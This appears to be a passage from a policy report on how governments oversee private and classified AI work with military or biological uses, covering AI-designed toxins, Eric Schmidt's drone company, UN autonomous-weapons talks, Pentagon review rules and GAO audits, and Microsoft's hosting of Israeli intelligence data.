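U.S. policy has since addressed computational work explicitly, but mostly exempts it. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that the government considers too dangerous to do at all. The policy covers proposals to create a dangerous biological agent designed on a computer, but treats purely computational research separately, in a clause quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even work that could help design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern" such as certain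 countries. A White House office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor the field, which may lead to rules later but does not require any company to tell those officials what it is doing.

The policy's review and reporting requirements might cover slightly more research than its bans. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announces stricter review and reporting for all life-sciences research, so a company with an NIH grant may have to report more about its work than it did in 2021. But the experiment was an overnight run for a conference talk, which a company would be unlikely to include in a grant proposal.

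Screening duties have advanced furthest for DNA. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make gene-synthesis companies check their orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening, according to the think tank FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The White House policy of 5 November partly meets that request by requiring recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers, who must verify both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service notes that these duties may not apply to the developers of design tools. They would not have affected Collaborations Pharmaceuticals,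 because making a nerve agent does not require ordering DNA.

The large AI developers have their own safeguards. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 that covers chemical and biological risks, and in June Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks and answer to an agency. In practice, chemistry seems to get little coverage. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a specialist blog post by osint4cbrne, finds that safety tests of these models measure biological risk in detail and mostly neglect chemical weapons.

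Such safeguards can expose misuse when customers depend on the developer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got round its biological safeguards, though it described them as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm. Anthropic could learn this because people were using its service. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was both developer and user, so its own staff could have removed any safeguard on its program.

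Proposals specific to chemistry have a similar limit. The OPCW advisers, who discuss the 2022 paper, suggest that vendors of chemical design software could check customers' identities and block dangerous requests. They recommend that the OPCW keep a list of vendors, warn them about the treaty and develop signs of misuse for national authorities to look for, but none of their recommendations would oblige a company to report its own work. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* proposes concentrating oversight on models that use sensitive synthesis data, plan synthesis on their own or control laboratory equipment, to spare low-risk research. The 2021 program designed molecules without working out how to make them, so it would probably have escaped this oversight. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* suggests withholding hazardous data from models, which might make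 a repeat of the experiment less productive but would not alert anyone to it.

### Whether the company would have to report today

An American company that repeated the run in December 2026, using its own money and computer, would almost certainly have no duty to report it. Congress has passed no broad AI law, and the federal policies concern funded work on biological agents. AI laws elsewhere that use compute thresholds would not cover a run on a ten-year-old Mac, and a search for large data centres would not find it.

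The authors proposed a hotline for alerting the authorities to anyone designing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. Ekins has since called for oversight of computational research that could be misused, and for an assessment of its benefits and risks before it starts. In the slides, he also asks whether the experiment should have been done at all, and worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

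A hotline does not oblige anyone to call, and only a colleague would have known about a run like this one. A legal duty to report would be hard to write, because drug companies predict toxicity every day in order to avoid it, and the rule would have to separate a deliberate search for poisons from ordinary work that turns some up. Regulators would also have little means of checking who had complied, and most reports would probably come from companies as conscientious as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The duty might still be worth having, because it would make concealment an offence and give an employee who saw such a run a clear breach to report.

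## Eric Schmidt's drone company and private testing of AI weapons

Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, founded a company in 2023 to build cheap attack drones that use AI to find and hit their targets. Unlike Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which had published its own experiment, Schmidt's company announced nothing at first. It changed its name several times and tested drones at a California office and in Ukraine. The public learned of it from Forbes magazine. No public evidence shows that the company broke any law. The work was undisclosed rather than covert, since Ukraine's defence ministry knew about it and took part in the tests.

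### What Forbes found in 2024

Forbes first reported the venture in early January 2024, and DroneXL's *Unveiling the Covert Drone Venture* (2024) repeated the report within days. Later that month Forbes named the company and its owner in an article still available as a repost, UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*. The reporters used business records and interviewed people in the drone industry, where the company was an open secret, according to six sources.

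Delaware filings showed that Swift Beat Holdings had become White Stork Group in September 2023. An Estonian holding company, Volya Robotics OÜ, was set up that December and had a legal director from Schmidt's family office, Hillspire, on its board. Volya identified Schmidt as its sole beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. The website of another firm, Aurelian Industries, listed a Hillspire IT manager's telephone number.

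In June, Forbes published another article, which UAS Vision also reposted, under the title *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*. Hillspire's office in Menlo Park is between houses, restaurants and a railway station, and neighbours had seen people flying small drones from its gated courtyard. Forbes did not report that these drones carried weapons. Two people familiar with Schmidt's activities in Kyiv said his team was also testing prototypes with the Ukrainian defence ministry. One of them had attended a demonstration for the 14th Regiment, a Ukrainian drone unit.

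According to Forbes, Schmidt responded to the January reports by renaming his drone company Project Eagle and speeding up development. The company hired at least a dozen people from Apple, SpaceX, Google, federal agencies and Schmidt's own philanthropy.

Many other sites covered White Stork in 2024, but most of what they published came from Forbes, and some details changed in the retelling. Forbes wrote that the company was developing a drone suitable for mass production. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI-generated entry on the company in its incident monitor, based on press coverage. That entry, OECD's *Eric Schmidt's White Stork develops AI-powered kamikaze drones for Ukraine* (2024), describes the company as already "mass-producing" the drones. A reader who counted the articles would overestimate the breadth of the evidence and might also overestimate the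 company's progress.

### From secret prototype to Pentagon supplier

The first official announcement came on 3 July 2025, when Schmidt, as chief executive of Swift Beat, signed a memorandum with Ukraine's defence minister in Denmark in the presence of President Zelenskyy. Swift Beat promised Ukraine priority deliveries at cost price, with targets of hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat have signed a memorandum* lists interceptors, quadcopters and strike drones in the agreement, along with work on stopping cruise and ballistic missiles.

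Some coverage treated the company as new. Khomenko wrote in *Ex-Google CEO’s Covert Drone Company to Supply Ukraine With AI Weapons* that Swift Beat had not previously appeared in public, although Forbes had printed its name eighteen months earlier.

By then the drones had been in combat for months. C. J. Chivers spent a year and a half reporting on AI-guided drones in Ukraine for an article in the New York Times Magazine of 31 December 2025. According to DroneXL's summary of the article, the company's Bumblebee quadcopters had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. Russian specialists had therefore examined the weapon before either government involved had said much about it. One Russian institute analysed a downed Bumblebee that April. A month later another Russian analyst, Aleksandr Lyubimov, published 49 pages on the drone. He also traced a photograph of a Bumblebee to a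 Reddit user who had found a broken one in the rubbish at a National Guard facility in Michigan.

In early 2026 the company became Perennial Autonomy. The American military now buys from it openly, and American forces in the Middle East are using its drones, according to the War Department's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Awards $500 Million Counter-UAS Contract*. Some of its test results are also public. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the company came first in long-range strike tests, according to a leaderboard on the competition's website, and received an order for 8,000 drones.

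The war was a good reason for much of the earlier secrecy. Russia bombs arms factories in Ukraine, and details of a drone's guidance would help Russian engineers defeat it. Scroll.media's *Eric Schmidt Builds Drone Interceptor That Most Often Shoots Down Shaheds* left out the interceptor's name for security reasons. Security is a weaker reason for hiding who owned the company. In January 2024 Schmidt argued in Foreign Affairs that most Western weapons had fared poorly against Russian jamming but, as Forbes pointed out, did not mention that he owned a company building drones to withstand it. Disclosing his ownership could have helped readers without helping Russia.

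### The case for the drones

Ordinary attack drones depend on a radio link to the pilot and often on satellite navigation, both of which Russian forces jam. The Bumblebee works out its position from cameras and motion sensors instead of satellites. Its software highlights soldiers, vehicles and bunkers on the pilot's screen. Once the pilot chooses a target, the drone can steer itself there even if the radio link fails.

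DroneXL opens its summary by crediting the drones with hit rates of over 70%, but later attributes the figure to a sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained. The figure is therefore the manufacturer's own claim, and DroneXL does not report how many attacks it is based on, the conditions, or what counted as a hit. The figure also does not show how often the software highlights a civilian as a soldier, which matters more in assessing whether the weapon is lawful.

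Russian assessments are better evidence because Russian analysts had no interest in advertising an American product, though they may have had reasons to alarm their own commanders. Lyubimov concluded that there were "no effective countermeasures" and that none were likely soon. Individual attacks provide less clear evidence. In April 2025 a Bumblebee hit a Russian armoured vehicle fitted with anti-drone protection, but the vehicle kept moving until a second Bumblebee immobilised it.

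The interceptor, called Merops, hunts Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. The US Army secretary told Congress that a Merops costs about $15,000 and a Shahed $30,000 to $50,000, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026). At those prices, the defender spends less than the attacker as long as more than half of the interceptors hit. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, put the hit rate as high as 95%. The company counts more than 4,000 Russian drones shot down since mid-2024, according to DefenseScoop. Both figures come from interested parties, but Merops would still be worth buying at a much lower hit rate.

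In a 2024 lecture at Stanford, Schmidt said that seeing Russian tanks destroy apartment buildings drove him "crazy" and that cheap robots could eliminate the need for ground battles, according to Business Insider. He has also said that such weapons could make invasion by land almost impossible. The war in Ukraine so far gives little support for this, since Russia has kept attacking on the ground while both sides use drones in enormous numbers.

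### What the rules reveal, and to whom

Export controls probably revealed the most about the company, though only to officials. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, an American company that manufactures weapons must register with the State Department even if it never exports any. It has to name its owners and senior officers and disclose any foreign parent, including an Estonian one. It also needs approval to send a weapon abroad, share technical data with foreigners or train foreign soldiers. Taking even one prototype to Ukraine for a test counts as an export. If the company followed these rules, the State Department knew what it was sending to Ukraine and who owned it.

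There are signs that it followed them. Schmidt told the Stanford audience, "I am now a licensed arms dealer", and the company had hired a former State Department official who had worked on defence trade controls. Neither fact shows which licences the company held. The State Department does not publish its list of registered companies, and it has to notify Congress only of proposed licences above a certain value. Its officials mainly consider who will receive a weapon and whether the sale suits American foreign policy, so an export licence does not show that the targeting software works.

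The regulations also do not require firms to register if they build items only for experiments or research. A company could therefore develop and test an AI-guided weapon in California without telling the State Department, if it sold nothing and kept the technical data from foreigners, including its own foreign employees.

Aviation rules can make a drone flight visible without disclosing much about its purpose. To test a small drone outdoors, a company must register it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and use a certified pilot. Most drones must also broadcast their identity and position by radio, which anyone nearby can pick up with a suitable receiver. The pilot may need permission to fly near an airport, but the company does not have to explain what the software is for. A 2018 law forbids flying an armed drone without the FAA's authorisation, so a private test with explosives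 would need the agency's approval, but the law does not cover a test of the guidance alone. The FAA's rules do not apply to indoor flights. In Ukraine, which closed its skies to civil aircraft in February 2022, the armed forces oversee test flights and have no reason to publicise them.

More people can consult company registers, but the registers contain less information. Delaware does not require companies to name their owners publicly. Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to report their owners to the US Treasury, in a database closed to the public, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. Estonia's register was more useful to Forbes. In June 2024 the Estonian holding company, Volya Robotics, was still the only company in the network that listed Schmidt as an owner, so the use of a foreign company made his ownership easier to prove. Registers are much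 less useful for finding out what a company makes. One firm in the network, also called Merops, gave its purpose as "aerospace engineering research and development", which is too broad to identify its products.

The customer's weapons review comes closest to addressing whether the drone should be used. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Ukraine is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews weapons under its own policies, and the Pentagon has separate rules for autonomous ones. A proper review of the Bumblebee would need test data on how well the software distinguishes soldiers from civilians, and the company would have to supply much of it. The results would go to the ministry's lawyers and commanders, and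 neither country has to publish them. It is not publicly known what review Ukraine carried out before the first combat flights. The duty to review falls on the state, so a private prototype needs no review until a government takes an interest in it.

A company could follow all these rules without the public learning that it was testing a weapon. Journalists supplied some of the missing information by combining the registers with what neighbours and insiders had seen. Forbes identified the company about five months after it was formed, well before the official announcement. But the reporters depended on a famous owner, industry insiders who were willing to talk, and drones that people could see over a courtyard wall. They could establish that the tests were happening, but not how well the targeting worked. Reporters would find out much less about a lesser-known company that worked indoors.

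### Autonomous-weapons talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the CCW's review conference that November was the obvious occasion to start negotiating one.

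The CCW meeting ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from the standpoint of someone who wants a treaty. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. By Thursday evening objections had spread to all the operative parts of the text.

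Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all these words, and by 3:30 they were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW.

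Even the majority's proposal might not have affected a company like Schmidt's while it was still developing its drones. Treaties of this kind bind states, and apply to companies only through national law. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans using or transferring the weapons but not developing them, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bans development too. The CCW also has no inspectors. A new protocol on the same model would apply when an army used or transferred a drone, after the private testing was over.

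The Bumblebee might also fall outside the strictest rules. Many proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons, such as those that people cannot adequately control, and limit others. Schmidt's engineers told Ukrainians that a person must designate the Bumblebee's target before it attacks. But software can determine which category a weapon falls into. Chivers found that another company in Ukraine, X-Drone, had developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person in control. The pilot can normally call off an attack, but if the link fails, the drone could keep pursuing targets on its own. It is unclear whether this has happened in combat.

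A treaty would have to require its members to pass laws on private development in order to cover it, for instance laws that make companies report tests of autonomous targeting to a national authority. The reports could be kept confidential, which would meet most of the wartime objection. None of the November conference drafts that Løvold describes includes such a requirement.

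## Classified military AI in the United States

Since the late 1980s the Pentagon has had to tell some members of Congress in confidence about secret programmes, including weapons work, that it hides from almost everyone else. These programmes are therefore classified rather than covert. It is less clear how much those members can find out about an AI system.

### Who learns about a special access programme

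A special access programme is classified work with tighter controls than ordinary Top Secret material. An officer with a Top Secret clearance still cannot see it unless the programme's managers add them to the access list. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programmes but not others, and it publishes no list of those that involve AI.

Federal law requires the Pentagon to report on the programmes every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. The Pentagon must also notify these four committees of a new programme and wait 30 days before starting it. The defense secretary can withhold the details from the full committees on security grounds, but must then inform the chair and the senior minority-party member of each, eight people in all. Several groups inside the department can see more.

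| Overseer | What they can examine | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four congressional committees | Reports on each programme's purpose, milestones and cost | The secretary can restrict the details to eight members |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Records and staff, through audits and investigations | The secretary can stop an inquiry on security grounds, though Congress has to hear of it |
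| Department lawyers | Whether a weapon is lawful | They work for the department they advise |
| The operational test office | Test plans and results for major weapons | Smaller programmes may fall outside its remit |

All of them can do this work in secret, so secrecy alone does not rule out oversight, which depends more on their staff and independence. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then halved the staff of the test office, which oversees 268 weapons systems, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for civil liberties. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate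 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### How the B-2 bomber led to reporting duties

Congress had no such reports when the Air Force began work on the B-2, a bomber designed to be almost invisible to radar. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes how Congress got them. The Pentagon imposed strict secrecy on stealth research in 1977 and started the bomber programme in 1979. Under a 1972 regulation, research was generally supposed to stay unclassified unless it produced an "unusually significant scientific" breakthrough that other nations did not know about. Stealth met that test, even though American engineers had taken part of the theory from Soviet technical journals.

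Only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes. In the early 1980s Senator John Glenn complained about the money going to secret contracts, and warned the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that hiding the B-2's cost was losing it support in Congress. Journalists also investigated, and Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his reporting on the secret research budget. In 1986 the two leading members of the House Armed Services Committee, Les Aspin and Bill Dickinson, wrote to Weinberger asking for the most basic figures, and he released some of them. Congress then required reporting on special access programmes in the defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989, and those requirements are still law. The Air Force showed the B-2 to the public in November 1988 and went on to buy 20, at a total cost of $44.7 billion.

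Collier takes the B-2 as evidence that Congress can oversee secret technology without exposing it. That seems fair for the B-2, but the bomber was unusually hard to overlook because it needed a converted car factory outside Los Angeles, thousands of workers and enough money for senators to notice in the budget. A team can adapt a commercial AI model for a secret purpose without a factory, a large workforce or spending that senators would notice.

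The reports also reflect Congress's concerns at the time. The law requires them to describe each programme, its milestones and its costs, but not how often a system mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Collier thinks that with AI the tension is less about cost than about the morality of targeting. The 1972 test for secrecy also fits AI badly, because a model that any company can buy is hardly a breakthrough unknown to other nations, although the way an army uses it might be.

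### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI will make this kind of oversight even harder. Deeks calls the problem a "double black box" in Just Security, a website on national security law. The argument has four steps.

1. Classification hides national security decisions from the public. Congress and the courts are supposed to check them on its behalf, but Congress is short of staff and expertise, and judges mostly defer to the executive.
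2. AI systems are often opaque. Users, and even programmers, generally cannot tell why a system made a particular recommendation.
3. Agencies are putting these systems into classified work. Outsiders then cannot see the decision, and the officials who made it cannot fully explain it.
4. It therefore becomes harder to establish whether a decision was lawful or wise, who was at fault if it went wrong, and whether the government can justify it.

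The claim about classification holds for the public and most of Congress. It is weaker for the cleared overseers, who have a legal right to information and eventually used that right in the case of the B-2. Deeks accepts that Congress sometimes works hard at oversight. Its weakness is that it depends on a handful of busy politicians knowing which questions to ask, and much of the pressure on Weinberger came from journalists and from members of Congress who had not been among the original eight.

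Opacity is a smaller obstacle than the phrase "black box" implies, because testers can count a model's mistakes without following its reasoning. They can show a target-recognition system thousands of images whose contents they know, and record how often it labels a bus as a missile launcher. Deeks's point is stronger in conditions that nobody thought to test, and after an attack, when an investigator wants to know why the system picked a particular vehicle. Results from combat are also hard to score because, as Sullivan notes, armies often never learn for certain what they hit. Military researchers found that misidentification lay behind about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, mostly before AI had much to do with choosing targets.

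Some of the opacity comes from contracts and could end with better ones, since nothing about neural networks prevents a buyer from insisting on test data. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked its suppliers to fill in worksheets about the safety of their AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, the unit found in a 2022 review that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information, or even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers.

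Even so, secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other worse. Most scientists who could interpret a model's test results lack the clearance to see them, and the members of Congress who have clearance mostly lack the expertise to interpret the results and can't show them to those scientists.

Several of Deeks's proposals address this gap. Congress could create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. It could also pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve secret operations abroad and report them to the intelligence committees. Failing that, it could require only reports, as it does for offensive cyber operations. Within the executive branch, Deeks wants lawyers to be involved before an agency decides to use an AI tool, and several agencies to review the riskiest tools.

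Deeks also hopes for help from allies, state governments and technology companies, which often know about secret work because the government needs their cooperation. This seems the least reliable part of the plan. An ally has influence only when the US government needs it, and a supplier may have less influence than it expects. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association describes as "unprecedented coercive actions". The Pentagon would find it harder to punish a joint committee, but Congress would first have to create one.

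### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the department's main rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The directive is public, even though many of the weapons are secret. It applies to every part of the department at every stage from design to use in combat, but not to the CIA, a separate agency, or to a company that develops a weapon with its own money before the department is involved. Civilian AI laws do little to fill these gaps, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military systems.

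The strictest requirement applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Before formal development, such a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Developers must restart the approval process if they substantially change the weapon's algorithms, missions or intended targets.

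Reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, and it does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Toh and Ayoub also point out that the testing standard became looser in 2023. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimise failures, whereas the current one requires "sufficient confidence" that it is.

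Many weapons are exempt from review by the three officials. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because they attack only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects are also exempt, as are some weapons that disable equipment without physical force. Staff are supposed to document each decision that a weapon is exempt.

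The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even though the weapon may be able to do more. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they are capable of full autonomy. Eric Schmidt's Bumblebee drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a pilot chooses its target. In that case, the Pentagon could buy it without any of these approvals.

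Directive 3000.09 also leaves out cyber weapons, so the armed forces could buy the hypothetical security company's model, which can break into a hospital's network, without a review under the directive. Software that recommends targets but is not itself a weapon does not need a review either. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 apparently covered such software. It required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI, but not to show the list to Congress. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026, according to the Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

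Where the senior review applies, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The waiver does not cover the legal review. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the congressional defence committees which weapon each waiver covers, why it was granted and how long it lasts. This requirement is probably the most useful recent addition to the system, because overseers learn about the exceptions without having to ask.

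It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. In 2019 it disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of any particular weapon. The military may have built no autonomous weapons outside the exempt categories by 2019, or programme managers may have designed their weapons to fit those categories. An outsider cannot tell which, but a cleared committee could find out by asking for the exemption records.

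The directive may soon change. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That deadline passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked what would happen to the safeguards. Gallego (2026) was particularly worried that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, and that the host country would then expel American forces.

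Because the directive is only department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected their targets, which would help with the problem Deeks raises of explaining an attack afterwards.

### What government auditors found in October 2026

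Most military AI is not a weapon and falls under softer guidelines, which the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. These are five ethical principles from 2020 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work for applying them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon was applying them in *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD*, published on 14 October 2026.

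GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included AI agents, automatic target recognition software and a system for seeing through camouflage. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (2026) reported the findings for NPR.

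Ten projects are a small sample, given that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 12% to 74%. A project with no matching requirements may still be safe, since it may have passed ordinary weapons tests. But the respondents were describing their own projects to an auditor and had reason to make them look good, so their admissions are fairly strong evidence that the guidelines are not reaching everyone.

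The count of 378 is also uncertain. Toh and Ayoub cite reports of more than 800 unclassified AI projects in 2023. The Pentagon is unlikely to have halved its use of AI since then, so the two figures presumably cover different things. Its inventories are secret, so the public cannot check either figure against them.

GAO found that the office responsible for the guidelines had trouble with staffing and with coordinating the rest of the department. In February, three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The chief AI officer, who runs the office, used to report to the deputy secretary, but in August 2025 the Pentagon moved the post down a level, under the research and engineering chief.

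The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "responsible" AI. According to GAO, the AI strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026 specified that Responsible AI should use models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A project could therefore comply with part of the guidelines by removing a supplier's safeguards.

GAO recommended that the AI office define roles in its coordinating forum, decide how often the forum meets, and deal with the staff shortage. Its review had limited success in detecting problems, but GAO cannot order anyone to fix them. It also suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI, which implies that the recommendations alone had not been enough. The ethical principles are not legally binding, so a project that ignores them breaks no law unless a contract or directive makes them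 compulsory.

### Suing for the contracts

Journalists have no right to enter a classified programme, but they can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue an agency that withholds them. The Intercept, an investigative news site, did this with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages on contracts that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), published in September 2026, describes these records.

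The official announcements had been vague, but the contracts commit the companies to building prototypes for purposes that include "warfighting", intelligence and automated decision-making. All four contracts also provide for the companies and the military to share information with each other. One document concerns the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other three companies. The records show that the companies were working closely with the military on how it would use their models, as well as selling it software.

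Many of the pages were heavily redacted, and they arrived more than a year after the parties had signed. They contain contract terms but no information about how well the models perform. The Intercept knew what to ask for because the Pentagon had announced the deals, but a records lawsuit is unlikely to uncover a programme that nobody suspects. If a reporter does ask about a programme whose existence is secret, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, and judges usually accept this. The Act also does not apply to private companies, so nobody could have used it to learn about Schmidt's drones before a government agency had papers on them.

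### The Pentagon's case for secrecy and speed

The B-2 illustrates the argument for secrecy, because Soviet engineers could have learned how to detect it from its outline alone. Military AI has similar weak points. An enemy that learned which kinds of camouflage defeat a recognition system could repaint its vehicles. But the Pentagon also thinks it handles secrecy badly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo that describes outdated classification procedures as "endangering" the department's mission and proposes using AI to manage them.

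The January strategy, which Sullivan quotes, treats AI as a race and ranks delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose resources. In September Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare, arguing that technology changes faster than the military buys it (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The administration denies that moving faster means giving up control, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability and systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Commanders say Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, has greatly reduced the time needed to identify and strike targets.

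Toh and Ayoub reply that many claims about how well these systems work remain untested, and that secrecy hides even basic facts from Congress. They also criticise the Pentagon for increasingly buying AI through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual rules on competition and disclosure. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The Brennan Center is an advocacy group and tends to assume the worst about each loophole, but most of the facts it relies on come from the Pentagon's own rules, budgets and audits.

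The Pentagon has the stronger argument about secrecy from adversaries, but that does not justify withholding information from committees and auditors who already hold clearances. It also has no bearing on the cuts to the test office, whose staff work in secret anyway. The argument about speed is harder to settle, because a slow military might lose soldiers to a faster enemy, while a hasty one might kill civilians or its own troops by mistake. Weighing these risks would require error rates from testing and combat, which the Pentagon does not publish. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would at least let cleared overseers count such incidents. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

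## What suppliers can see: Unit 8200 and ChatBIT

Armies and intelligence services rent computing from commercial companies and build on AI models that those companies publish. A supplier that stays connected to its customer can therefore learn about work that is kept secret from the public. Microsoft hosted data for Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, and could examine bills, emails and account records when journalists reported a breach of its terms. Meta had no comparable records when Chinese military researchers adapted its Llama model, because Llama is an open-weight model that anyone can download.

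### A phone-call archive on Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents that The Guardian obtained.

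The project followed a meeting in late 2021 at which the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate, customised area of Azure. Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls its own servers could hold, and its staff talked of storing "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio. Other Israeli units also used Azure, so the call archive was smaller than that. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report that also ran in the Irish Examiner, later put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes.

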